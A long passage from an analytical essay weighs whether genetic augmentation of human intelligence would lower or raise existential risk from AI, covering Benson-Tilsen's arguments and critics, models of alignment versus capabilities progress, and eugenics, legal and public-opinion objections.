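The last row allows 5 or 10 years for clinics to expand after the first births. That delay matters because Benson-Tilsen's plan needs many augmented people. Parents and doctors may well want to see the first children reach school age before many others follow. Laws could add to the delay, especially in the United States, where Congress bars regulators from considering applications for heritable gene editing.

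A sceptic in the discussion where the $200 million estimate appeared expected a wait of about 50 years, until about 2077. That is only seven years later than the slow case. A few failed experiments and a cautious regulator would be enough to cause a wait that long, even if the biology is possible.

The first researchers would arrive after 26 years in the fast case and 43 in the slow one. Money can shorten only the stages before the first births, which take 6 of those years in the fast case and 18 in the slow one. If the hazard stayed at 5% a year, humanity would have about a 26% chance of lasting until the first researchers in the fast case and 11% in the slow one. GeneSmith, who wants the technology built, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI takes over before the first generation grows up, and calls the children a backup plan.

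## Whether more intelligent people would lower or raise AI risk

Strongly augmented adults would choose their own careers. Some would study alignment, some would join AI companies, and others would write laws or campaign against AGI. Augmentation lowers existential risk only if it speeds up efforts to make AGI safe or prevent its development more than it speeds up efforts to build it. If augmentation sped up capabilities research most, the benefits calculated earlier for a faster augmentation plan would become losses.

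Benson-Tilsen has set out both sides at length. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he lists every way he could think of that augmentation might raise the risk, though he doesn't believe many of them as written. He assumes that anyone who wants augmentation can have it, because he thinks reserving it for people of good character would be impractical and ethically fraught. This assumption makes it harder to argue for augmentation, since an open programme will also benefit people who go on to build AGI.

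### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument for augmentation comes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Most people who think raising human intelligence would be bad also think lowering it would be bad. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out that these people must believe the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. Few values of any quantity have this property, so Bostrom and Ord ask for a reason to think the present level of intelligence does. Without one, they suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists.

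They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only about 6% preferred the other group's.

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, applies the test to AI. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't lower existential risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably help. He adds that this isn't really a proof.

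Bostrom and Ord give two reasons to doubt that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. Evolution favours reproduction rather than well-being, and some drawbacks of a larger brain, such as the extra food it needs, no longer matter in modern life. The case for trusting evolution is weaker still for AI risk, because none of our ancestors had to decide whether to build AGI.

An opponent could also object that the change itself would do harm. Bostrom and Ord respond with a thought experiment. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and scientists develop a gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to prevent this, yet the result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves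 in the first place.

However, someone who fears AGI can pass the reversal test, because they may accept that lower intelligence would have been safer. Dai argued around 2011 that humans are at best barely intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence. If he was right, a slightly less intelligent species might never build AGI, and a slightly more intelligent one would build it sooner but still fail to align it. Only a much more intelligent species would both build AGI and align it. Risk would then rise with intelligence before falling, and the test can't show whether humanity is past the peak. Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and strong augmentation is a large change.

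Benson-Tilsen mentions another way to pass the reversal test. Institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in ability could make institutions less able to restrain dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord would treat this as a transition cost, which is temporary while the benefits are permanent. That answer fails if the transition leads to extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit.

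Other philosophers have criticised the test in general. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way of meeting their challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Birch criticises it in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (2008) as part of an "economistic" approach to ethics. An earlier article by Birch, which Bostrom and Ord had quoted, argued that nobody would gain an advantage if every parent chose a more intelligent child. That objection hardly applies to AI risk, because everyone benefits if somebody solves alignment.

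The test is a fair challenge to people who oppose augmentation out of general unease. But a donor can't use it to estimate how likely augmentation is to reduce AI risk, so they have to consider what more intelligent people would do.

### Reasons to expect less risk

Good outcomes usually take more knowledge than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. It is also easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to get usable energy from it. Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra ideas help people with good aims more than people who are merely careless, and he expects this to hold for AGI.

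This conclusion follows only if extra intelligence speeds up alignment research by a larger factor than AGI development. If alignment is harder than building AGI, it needs more ideas, but it is also further from completion. If both went twice as fast, AGI would still come first.

More intelligent people might lower AI risk, partly because alignment allows no second chance and so requires foresight. Trial and error takes time however clever people are, but foresight depends more on ability. Benson-Tilsen thinks designing a good government also requires foresight, since a country can't try out dozens of governments for a century each.

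Bostrom makes a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He distinguishes state risks, which build up the longer humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come from going through a particular transition. Building superintelligence is a step risk, so the danger depends on how well people have prepared for it rather than on when it happens. He expects cognitive enhancement to bring machine intelligence sooner, because more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science. On balance he still favours enhancement, because he would rather have more competent people oversee the transition, even if it happens somewhat earlier.

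His argument is strongest if alignment mainly requires working things out in advance. If researchers learn most from experiments on advanced models, as Carlsmith and Leike hope, they also need time with those models, which a faster transition would shorten.

A comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a simpler reason for optimism. Humans developed technology almost as soon as they were intelligent enough to, so they are probably still close to the minimum intelligence it requires. An average gain of only 20 or 30 IQ points might make people much better at problems like alignment. But it would also help them build AGI, so the argument suggests that augmentation would have large effects, without showing that they would be good.

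### Abundance and the wish to build AGI

Benson-Tilsen argues that developers would find it harder to justify AGI in public if millions of very intelligent people were already curing diseases and making energy and housing cheap.

One critic doubted that this would change much, arguing that companies build AGI because they think they can and because they expect it to arrive sooner, cost less and work without sleep, not because they foresee a shortage of clever people. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wasn't confident either way, but that his main concern was the politics of a ban. A company can excuse its own work by saying that others would do it anyway, but that isn't an argument against a worldwide ban, so opponents of a ban talk about cancer cures instead. Augmentation could weaken that objection by offering another route to the cures.

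Prosperity might also make a society more careful. People who feel secure are freer to think about the long term, and governments with spare capacity can monitor AI companies and negotiate treaties. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that some brilliant children turn to AI because school isolates them and AI is something they can work on alone, though he has no idea whether this is true of 4% or 40% of them. If there were many brilliant children, they could find friends and might prefer to do science together.

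His evidence is the centuries-long trend towards longer lives, less war and more generous welfare. But the economic growth behind that trend also paid for nuclear weapons and the data centres that companies now use to train AI. Yudkowsky has argued that slower economic growth would improve humanity's chances, because capabilities research is easier to divide among many people than alignment research is. The abundance argument is therefore better support for an existing ban than a reason to expect safety without one.

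### Whether abler people would see the danger

Even most leaders of capabilities research don't want everyone to die, so they would stop if they understood that AGI would kill them. Benson-Tilsen thinks more intelligent researchers would understand this sooner. He compares them to someone who sees the first thousand cases of an epidemic and immediately understands how fast it will grow. He accepts that very intelligent people also deceive themselves when it suits them, but thinks self-deception is harder for them when a danger feels concrete and near.

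He also expects social pressure to help. Capabilities researchers can now dismiss clever critics as knowing little about AI. That would be harder if there were many people who were clearly more able than the researchers and knew more about AI, and almost all of them warned against building it.

Events in 2026 suggest that understanding the danger of AI isn't enough to reduce it. The AI company employees who signed the July statement understood that AI might develop too fast, but competition still kept their companies from slowing down alone. Augmented researchers would face the same competition, so their understanding would lower the risk mainly if it helped them reach an agreement to slow down.

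Benson-Tilsen argues that augmentation would strengthen the majority who don't want anyone to build AGI. A few people with sole access to it might use their advantage to escape regulation, but if everyone had access, the public would also become better at restraining anyone who tried. This requires enough voters and officials to be augmented. Reprogenetics can't augment people who are already alive, so for the first few decades the public would be trying to restrain people more able than itself.

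### Reasons to expect more risk

*HIA and X-risk part 2* divides capabilities research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas with huge sums, and "Blue" work, which explores new ones. Blue work may gain most from augmentation because it depends most on difficult ideas. It also suits people who like ambitious technical puzzles and working alone. It is the hardest kind to police, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it does most to bring AGI closer in the long run. Many small groups do Blue work separately, and a few hard ideas might let them combine their results.

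Large-scale research depends less on rare ideas, but AI companies have the money and prestige to recruit able people. Their work has grown rapidly even as warnings about AGI have become common. Augmented children would hear similar warnings as they grew up, and see similar salaries on offer.

The public announcement of a successful method could do harm by speeding up AI decades before any augmented person joined the field. Companies might hurry to finish AGI before augmented people could replace or restrain them. A government that saw a rival country raising more intelligent children, and couldn't get the technology itself, might seek AGI to avoid falling behind.

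Alignment research may also make poorer use of added talent. Benson-Tilsen gives these reasons:

- Capabilities researchers can try many ideas and see which ones work, but the most important alignment problems may appear only in an actual AGI.
- A new training method can be combined with many existing systems, so one advance leads to others. An advance in alignment often just rules out some possible solutions.
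- Alignment researchers need to understand the known obstacles before they can choose a promising direction, so it is harder to divide the work among many people.
- Alignment takes more patience, humility and willingness to drop an interesting but irrelevant problem, and IQ is a poor guide to these traits.

He infers that capabilities research benefits from many somewhat more intelligent people, whereas alignment research benefits mainly from a few extremely intelligent ones. This suggests that the modest increases in intelligence available from embryo selection today could do more harm than good, even if strong augmentation would help.

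A small rise in average intelligence increases the number of extremely able people by a larger factor than the number of very able people, which weakens the contrast. If a group's average IQ rose from 100 to 107 and the spread stayed the same, about 2.8 times as many people would score above 130, and about 6.5 times as many above 160. There would still be far more people above 130 than above 160, so alignment wouldn't necessarily gain more.

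Regulation is likely to lag behind both kinds of research because officials and the public need time to understand the danger, and persuading them is slow. Better ideas don't speed this up much. Lobbyists for AI companies may also benefit more from extra talent than lobbyists for regulation would. The effect could be sudden. For example, governments can tolerate some tax evasion, but if evaders became slightly better at hiding money than inspectors are at finding it, the tax system might stop working altogether.

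The people who use augmentation first may be unusually willing to ignore rules. Parents who accept an untested and controversial technology may be overconfident about technology in general, and may pass that overconfidence on to their children. Countries that allow augmentation despite foreign pressure may ignore a treaty on AI too. Some of the children might lose their loyalty to society if they were persecuted for being augmented. The first generation could also become a close-knit group that shares the same mistakes, and the public might trust them too much.

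Finally, building an aligned AGI requires most of the same capabilities research as building any other AGI. If capabilities research is on course to produce AGI before alignment is solved, speeding up both by the same factor makes that happen sooner.

Benson-Tilsen responds that each of these objections describes a fault in society that intelligence could help correct. If society sends its most able people into capabilities research, somebody needs to find out why and change that, which is a hard intellectual problem. He doubts the sincerity of critics who don't work on it. This is unfair, because a critic may reasonably think nobody can correct the fault before the augmented children choose their careers.

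### Ability without wisdom

One worry is that augmentation would raise people's ability to build powerful technology without raising the wisdom they need to use it well. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control, and who would be dangerous, whereas a child who gained both wouldn't do much damage.

One reader thought this was the best argument against augmentation. The first methods will probably target IQ because scientists can measure it. Nobody has a comparable test of wisdom, and creating one and collecting enough genetic data would take too long. The reader also thought wisdom might be easier to teach than other mental abilities, and Benson-Tilsen agreed that better ideas, together with some intelligence, could increase it.

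In their 2008 paper *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a more general version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. It is easier to do great harm than to do equally great good.
2. As science advances, smaller groups become able to kill enormous numbers of people.
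3. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, and a few people would misuse the results.
4. People should therefore look for ways to improve moral character too, including biological ones, and cognitive enhancement without them could leave humanity worse off.

Their first premise is almost the same as Benson-Tilsen's claim that good outcomes take more knowledge than bad ones. He concludes that people need more ideas, whereas they conclude that more ideas are dangerous unless people also become more moral. Both conclusions can be right at different times, because early progress may mainly help people who can do harm with little knowledge, while later progress may help people seeking good outcomes, who need more knowledge.

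In *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010), Elizabeth Fenton replied that Persson and Savulescu undervalued the benefits of science. She argued that moral enhancement would itself require major scientific advances, so holding back cognitive enhancement could delay it. Persson and Savulescu answered in *The Turn for Ultimate Harm* that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. John Harris objected to moral enhancement itself in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He argued that people can't be virtuous unless they are free to do wrong, and that better reasoning is one of the main ways people become more moral.

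Persson and Savulescu worried most about people who want to cause a catastrophe, such as terrorists. In most accounts of AGI ruin, the builders are careless, mistaken or afraid of losing a race, but don't want to harm anyone. Kinder builders would make some of the same mistakes, so moral enhancement would help mainly by making people more cautious on behalf of strangers and future generations. Harris's point is also limited here, because better reasoning about ethics doesn't by itself remove competitive pressure.

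### Dai's objection

Dai once argued that humanity needed more geniuses to solve alignment, but in a comment on Benson-Tilsen's post he gave a reason to doubt that they would try. He estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on AI risk. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, does not. Ten years earlier, most of them might never have thought about AI, but that no longer seemed to Dai a good enough excuse. He inferred that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, augmentation might create new strategic problems without producing people who could handle them.

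Another commenter pointed out that his population estimate assumed an average IQ of 100 everywhere. Test makers set that average using people in rich, healthy countries, and small changes in the average greatly alter how many people score very high. Dai had AI systems redo the estimate under different assumptions.

| Assumed average IQ | People above 145 |
|---|---|
| 100 worldwide | 11 million |
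| 90 worldwide | 1 million |
| Separate regional averages, with 105 for East Asia | 7.5 million |
| The same, but with 103 for China | 5.9 million |

The regional figures are uncertain too. The commenter warned that Chinese averages may rely too heavily on tests in Shanghai and Beijing, which would make them too high.

Correcting the number doesn't answer the objection, because even one million is far more than the number of people working on AI risk. Dai said his view of augmentation now depended most on what strategic competence would look like afterwards. Benson-Tilsen tentatively answered that strategic competence needs high intelligence and other rare traits that nobody has identified. He suggested that people who already have those traits could achieve much more if they were more intelligent, and that intelligence can partly replace the traits in people who lack them, but only inefficiently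 and with the right ideas to learn from. He compares this to understanding other people's feelings, which an intelligent person with no natural gift for it can learn with a lot of effort.

Ability can matter to who works on a problem even if only a small share of very able people work on it. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI safety and 300 of them have an IQ above 145. If there are 5.9 million people with an IQ that high worldwide, about one in 20,000 of them works on AI safety, compared with about one in 3 million of everyone else. They would then be about 150 times as likely to do this work. Nobody has measured the real figures, but almost any field of research would show a similar pattern.

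The same figures show why Dai's objection is still serious. If one augmented person in 20,000 went into AI safety, a million of them would supply only 50 safety researchers. AI companies also hire very able people, so capabilities research would gain too. A plan for augmentation therefore needs a reason to expect the children to choose alignment more often than comparable people do today.

One such reason is that about three-quarters of the people above 145 in the last row of the table live in East Asia, while much of the debate about AI risk has been in English. Another is that many others are children or have retired. Families who wanted augmentation partly because of AI risk would probably talk to their children about the risk, though the children might disagree with them. Benson-Tilsen himself concludes that good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture are very important to the plan.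 Both would also cost money, which an estimate of laboratory spending leaves out.

According to another forum user, Dai would still prefer to pause AI and work on augmenting human intelligence, much as he suggested in 2011.

### What studies of gifted children show

The best long-term evidence on very high ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Researchers had children take the SAT, an American university entrance exam, before they turned 13. Most hadn't yet studied the material, so the exam mainly tested their reasoning. It also separated children who would all have scored nearly perfectly on a test for their own age. The researchers then followed the children for decades.

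Kell, Lubinski and Benbow reported in 2013 on 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, equivalent to an IQ of about 156. By age 38, 44% had earned a doctorate, compared with about 2% of American adults. In 2014 the same psychologists reported on 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematics, then about 50 years old. This group had published 7,572 refereed articles and held 681 patents, or about 4.6 articles and 0.4 patents per person. About 4% had tenure at a major research university.

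Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) studied 1,586 participants within the top 1%. Among those with the same level of degree, the ones with higher mathematics scores before age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Intelligence therefore seems to keep predicting research output well above the level at which Muehlhauser doubted that it improved rationality.

These studies can't show how much intelligence contributed to the participants' achievements, because nobody increased the children's intelligence experimentally. Many of the children had educated parents, and families had to agree to take part. A high score could also lead to advanced classes, encouragement and a place at a better university. Comparing people with degrees at the same level removes only some of these influences. The participants' interests and working hours also differed. An augmented child might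 have the ability without the determination that often accompanied it in these studies.

The studies provide even less evidence about strategic judgement. Articles, patents and university posts measure success at work that somebody already rewards. They don't show whether a person chose an important problem, noticed a danger or refused to do harmful work. If every participant had joined a company to build AGI as fast as possible, the group's patents and publications might have looked even more impressive. The evidence supports the claim that augmented people would speed up research, but it doesn't show which research they would speed up.

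### When alignment gains more than capabilities

Alignment could advance relative to capabilities even if most augmented researchers worked for AI companies, because it starts with far fewer researchers. Suppose alignment has 10 exceptional researchers and capabilities has 1,000, in line with Dickens's estimate that capabilities research receives about 100 times as much investment. If 100 augmented researchers arrived and 10 chose alignment, those 10 would double the number there, while the other 90 would add only 9% to capabilities. If extra people were equally useful in both fields, alignment would advance relative to capabilities as long as more than about 1% of them chose it.

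Extra people may be less useful in alignment, though. In the model from the discussion of pauses, progress grows with the number of researchers raised to a power *a*. If *a* is 0.25 for alignment, doubling its researchers speeds it up by 19%, still more than a 9% gain for capabilities. If *a* is 0.1, alignment speeds up by only 7%, less than capabilities.

Augmented people might also have ideas that larger numbers of ordinary researchers couldn't supply. Suppose they do the part of a field's work that depends on hard ideas three times as fast, and don't affect the rest. If that part makes up a share *h* of the work, the whole field speeds up by this factor:

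1 ÷ ((1 − *h*) + *h* ÷ 3)

Suppose also that when these people start work, alignment would have a 20% chance of being solved before AGI arrives without them. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation being a factor of three in the ratio of the two finishing times. If alignment speeds up by a factor *A* and capabilities by a factor *C*, the new chance is:

Φ(−0.84 + ln(*A* ÷ *C*) ÷ ln 3)

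Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ(−0.84) is the original 20%. The numbers are invented, but they show how the result depends on which field needs hard ideas more.

| Share of alignment that needs hard ideas | Share of capabilities that needs hard ideas | Alignment speeds up | Capabilities speeds up | Chance alignment finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 2.1 times | 1.25 times | 36% |
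| 50% | 30% | 1.5 times | 1.25 times | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 12% |
| 30% | 80% | 1.25 times | 2.1 times | 9% |

The top rows are plausible if companies reach AGI mainly by building larger systems, since money and chips limit that work more than ideas do. The bottom rows fit exploratory research better, especially if patience and wisdom limit alignment as much as intelligence does. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to need new ideas, so he has more reason to worry about the bottom rows than people who expect today's methods to be enough. But those people probably expect AGI before any augmented children grow up.

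How a pause affects this comparison depends on what it stops. If it stops only large training runs, the remaining research is exploratory, the kind that gains most from augmentation. A complete ban can make augmentation useful even when both fields speed up equally.

Suppose a ban on AGI development holds for another 20 years, AGI would take 10 more years after that, and alignment needs 40 years from now. Without augmentation, AGI arrives in year 30, 10 years before alignment is solved. If augmented people double the speed of both kinds of research, they solve alignment in year 20, and AGI arrives in year 25. But if some of them also helped developers evade the ban from year 10, AGI would arrive in year 15, five years before alignment is solved.

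## Ethical and political objections to funding augmentation

A donor who thinks it is wrong to choose a child's genes for the benefit of other people won't fund reprogenetics, however much it might lower AI risk. Other donors can weigh the ethical objections against the benefits. Opposition can slow the work, and in the earlier timelines model, getting a method in 10 years instead of 5 lowers the risk reduction by 2.4 percentage points at a 5% yearly hazard. Controversy can also damage the other causes a donor supports.

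### The charge of eugenics

Eugenics is an ideology of controlling human reproduction to improve the population. In the first half of the 20th century, many governments used it to justify pressuring or forcing hundreds of thousands of people into sterilisation, and in Nazi Germany it helped justify mass murder.

When Benson-Tilsen posted *New cause area* on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, one participant replied that each new discussion of the subject did harm. The participant thought an association with eugenics undermined the work many effective altruists do on health in poor countries, and put off people from groups that eugenicists had persecuted, even if nobody mentioned race. The participant was tired of writing the same comment every six months and doubted that anyone in the movement had the tact to avoid this damage.

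Benson-Tilsen said the earlier threads helped him understand this reaction, but he asked to be distinguished from that history. He opposes paying particular kinds of people to have children, and thinks any couple should be able to use reprogenetics, whatever their ancestry. He conceded that a newcomer might be unable to tell whether the movement's interest in the subject was eugenic, and said he hadn't thought much about that problem. His reply therefore answers the moral charge better than the practical one. Neither of them had figures on how many people the subject drives away.

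His essay *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* gives a fuller answer. He doesn't think coercion alone made eugenics wrong. If a government paid only light-skinned people to have children, it would force nobody, but the policy would still be wrong. He thinks eugenicists shared the belief that some traits are good and others bad, and that society should make sure children are born with the good ones. He would leave the choice to parents, who care most about how their own child's life goes. He compares this to free speech. Some things are better left unsaid, but that doesn't justify having a ministry decide what people may say.

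Some critics think that choosing a child's traits gives even two parents too much control. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, applies the word to a company that lets parents choose between embryos. *Consent and its discontents*, an article on the research database UK Biobank, objects specifically to screening for intelligence. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also made an early attempt at a standard intelligence test, and research on the heritability of intelligence has long been tied up with racism. A field can outgrow its origins, as statistics did, which Galton also helped to found. But good intentions are not much of a safeguard, because eugenicists included progressives and respected scientists who thought they were doing good.

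Another participant in the Forum exchange pointed out that Benson-Tilsen won't control how people use the technology. The participant expected that if Bulgarians adopted it and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would treat Romanians as inferior. Benson-Tilsen replied that augmented children would vary so much that nobody could draw a clear line between them and other children, but added that he hadn't investigated this worry.

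His reply is convincing for small gains but not for strong augmentation. If a group's average IQ rose by 7 points, about a third of other people would still score above the group's new average, but only about one in 2,300 would if it rose by 50 points.

A third participant feared that dictators would impose traits on their subjects and that democracies would have to compete. Benson-Tilsen answered that dictators could already force people to use IVF and embryo testing but apparently don't, though better methods might tempt them. He favours international rules against forcing people to have children or imposing personality traits on them, and would oppose work to improve a genetic score for obedience.

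### The motivational firewall

Benson-Tilsen's essay warns that people can use a large benefit to society to justify overriding an individual's rights. His main reason for promoting augmentation is a benefit to everyone, so he proposes a "motivational firewall". Under it, AI risk can motivate his work on reprogenetics, but nobody may use it to pressure parents into a reproductive choice. He promises to be open about his motive and to set clear limits on what he does. He also wants to show that reprogenetics would be good for families even if AI posed no danger.

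A funder who ranks grants by how much they reduce existential risk would have reasons to break this rule. An average child would need 105 extra IQ points to reach Benson-Tilsen's target of 205, about twice as many as a child who would otherwise score 155. The cheapest way to reach the target may be to find brilliant couples and pay them to take part, which is close to the eugenic policy of encouraging "desirable" people to have children. The funder would also want the children to study alignment, so it might favour parents who would push them towards it.

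One participant in the Forum exchange suggested that charities could offer free intelligence enhancement to people who also accepted a moral enhancement, such as greater empathy. They called this voluntary but admitted that it raised hard questions about who would define moral improvement. Parents who couldn't afford intelligence enhancement would have to accept the charity's idea of good character to get it, while richer parents could avoid that condition by paying. The firewall should prevent this kind of pressure.

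A funder could probably keep to the firewall by paying for laboratory research, safety tests and wider access, but never for recruiting parents or guiding children's careers. It should publish these limits before any children are born. It could also ask whether it would defend each grant to someone who thought AI was harmless. Research that also helps prevent disease would pass this test, but payments to gifted couples would not.

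These limits would make augmentation less effective against AI risk. A donor who accepts them has to estimate its benefits assuming that parents choose for their own reasons and that the children are free to ignore AI.

### Access, disability, consent and safety

Martschenko and Trejo warn in *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'* that unequal access could turn existing inequality into partly genetic inequality. They say one cycle of IVF in the United States costs $15,000 to $20,000 and most couples who use it need three or four, for a total of $45,000 to $80,000. Testing costs extra, and the genetic scores work best for people of European ancestry. Graduates were more willing than others to select embryos for educational success in a survey by Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*. The gains could build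 up over generations, along with inherited wealth.

The best reply is that donors can help widen access. They could pay for genetic data from other ancestries and require open licences, and laboratory-made eggs could eventually make IVF much cheaper. But cheaper access wouldn't prevent contests for status, such as a race to have taller sons. One reader of *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* objected that Benson-Tilsen's commitments ruled out every plausible way to stop such a race, and Benson-Tilsen admitted a significant tension.

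Disability advocates often object that selecting against a trait implies that people who have it are worth less. They also fear that society will support disabled people less if fewer are born. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, raises a similar worry about stigma. The usual reply is that wanting a healthy child doesn't imply contempt for people who are ill, just as vaccinating children against polio doesn't insult people who have had it. This reply answers the objection about worth, but not the fear of losing support. Laws against genetic discrimination would help, as would giving disability groups a real say in policy, which Benson-Tilsen supports.

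Future children can't consent to their parents' choice to select or edit embryos. Ishii fears that parents who choose an embryo by its score may treat the child as a product and restrict the child's life to make the prediction come true. A common reply in bioethics is that nobody consents to their genes, and that a child born from a selected embryo would not otherwise have existed. This reply is a weaker defence of editing, because an editing mistake could cause a disease that neither parent carried. The reply also doesn't address the burden on children who learn that donors paid for the technology in the hope that children like them would save the world.

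Selection is much safer than editing because it uses embryos that IVF produces anyway. Ishii cites a meta-analysis that found that taking cells from an embryo for testing didn't worsen the health of newborns. Ishii also cites a 2022 study that linked higher IQ to a greater risk of Parkinson's disease. Parents could screen for such risks at the same time, but only the ones researchers know about.

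Editing errors could pass to later generations, and Meyer and colleagues note that experts have called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. Supporters of editing can reply that nobody should edit a future child until the method has proved safe in animals. This is a good reply, but it requires delay. Parents might reasonably take some risk to spare a child a fatal disease, but an embryo that would become a healthy child has much more to lose. A funder who expects AGI soon may be too impatient to judge when editing for intelligence is safe enough.

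### The law in three countries

| Country | Screening embryos for intelligence | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal | Blocked, because regulators can't consider applications |
| United Kingdom | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| China | Probably not permitted | A crime |

The United States has no specific law on embryo screening. Thompson reports in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in January 2026 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening outside research. The society's opinion isn't binding. Congress blocks heritable editing through a clause in its annual spending laws.

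British clinics may test embryos only for purposes listed in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, such as avoiding a serious condition that runs in the family. Thompson, who heads the regulator, says a clinic also breaks the law if it chooses an embryo using scores calculated abroad. Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* argues that patients have a legal right to their genetic data and may send it abroad for scoring, so it makes no sense to stop doctors helping them interpret the results. Thompson disputes that data protection law gives patients a right to an embryo's data. The Act also bars clinics from implanting edited embryos, with an exception for replacing faulty mitochondria, which have their own DNA.

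Chinese guidelines limit embryo testing to single-gene diseases, chromosomal disorders and a few other medical uses. Ishii infers that they probably rule out polygenic screening. Implanting an edited embryo has also been a criminal offence in China since 2021, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

A donor can still pay for cell research and animal tests, but each of these countries would have to change its law before clinics there could use a method that relied on editing. That could add years to even the fast schedule described earlier.

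### What the public thinks

Support for selecting against disease is consistently high, but support for selecting on intelligence depends heavily on the question.

| Survey of American adults | Question | Disease | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, January 2022 | How likely would you be to use free, safe screening to raise your child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%, if you were already having IVF? | Not asked | 43% likely, on average |
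| Furrer and colleagues, published May 2024 | Do you approve of screening embryos for this condition or trait? | 79% approve for heart disease | 37% approve, 23% are unsure |
| University of Oxford, published August 2026 | Would you test embryos for this? | 79% would test for heart disease | 65% would test for low IQ |

The table paraphrases the questions. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) also asked a more general question, "Do you approve or disapprove of people using polygenic embryo screening?", and 72% approved. In a separate experiment with 192 people, approval was lower when participants read a list of concerns first. Much of the support may therefore come from people who haven't thought about the drawbacks.

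The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos* describes a second experiment, in which people chose between two embryos. They were 40 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo if it had a raised chance of heart disease, and 32 points less likely if it had a raised chance of low IQ. A sample of 623 people in China gave similar results. According to the paper, much of the higher support in this study may be due to asking about avoiding low IQ rather than selecting for high IQ. However, avoiding low IQ is also the framing that disability advocates have most reason to oppose.

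Benson-Tilsen roughly guessed that 30% of people support using reprogenetics to increase intelligence and 45% support using it to prevent disease. The first figure is close to Furrer and colleagues' result, but the second is far too low for embryo screening. Editing is less popular than screening. Meyer and colleagues found that 58% of people had no moral objection to screening for "medical and nonmedical traits", but only 41% had no moral objection to editing.

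Public opinion could change quickly. Most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born. Opposition could also grow. *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies*, published in November 2025 by the conservative think tank EPPC, reported that four in five voters had at least some concerns about the future of embryo screening. None of these poll questions was about raising a child's IQ by 50 points, so the results are weak evidence of how much support strong augmentation would have.

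### The cost to a funder's other work

A large funder has more to lose from controversy than a small one. Suppose a funder's other grants would remove 50 basis points of existential risk, and an augmentation grant would remove 1 more. If controversy made the other grants 2% less effective, that loss would cancel the gain. A private donor with no other projects could make the same grant without that loss.

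That donor's choice may still harm other people. Health charities linked to effective altruism could lose trust over a grant they had no part in. If they did less health work as a result, a calculation of existential risk wouldn't include that loss, but most donors would want to count it.

Press coverage already links augmentation to unpopular technology billionaires. Mother Jones (2026) described Benson-Tilsen's work in an issue about "our new AI overlords" and noted that Peter Thiel had funded MIRI. One participant in the Forum exchange thought the public would find healthy, happy children a more compelling reason to support reprogenetics than AI risk. A funder could emphasise that benefit, but concealing the AI motive would break the firewall's promise of honesty and could cause a worse scandal later.

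### Which objections apply to adults

The same participant suggested working on adult methods in parallel, because adults can choose for themselves. This would avoid several of the objections.

| Objection | Reprogenetics | Adult methods |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenics | Yes | Mostly no, because nobody selects who is born |
| Future children can't consent | Yes | No |
| Harm to later generations | Yes, especially from editing | No, if the changes stay in the brain |
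| Stigma for disabled people | Yes | Yes, but less directly |
| Unequal access and discrimination | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure to take part | On parents | On workers, students and soldiers |

Adults already use drugs to try to improve their thinking. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* cites studies in which between 2% and 45.6% of healthy people had used some form of cognitive enhancement. If a stronger method worked, employers might expect staff to use it, and AI companies racing each other might press their researchers hardest to do so. The firewall would therefore have to protect adults too. They could stop taking a drug they regretted, but might not be able to reverse brain surgery or gene editing.

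## What an extra dollar buys: a worked comparison

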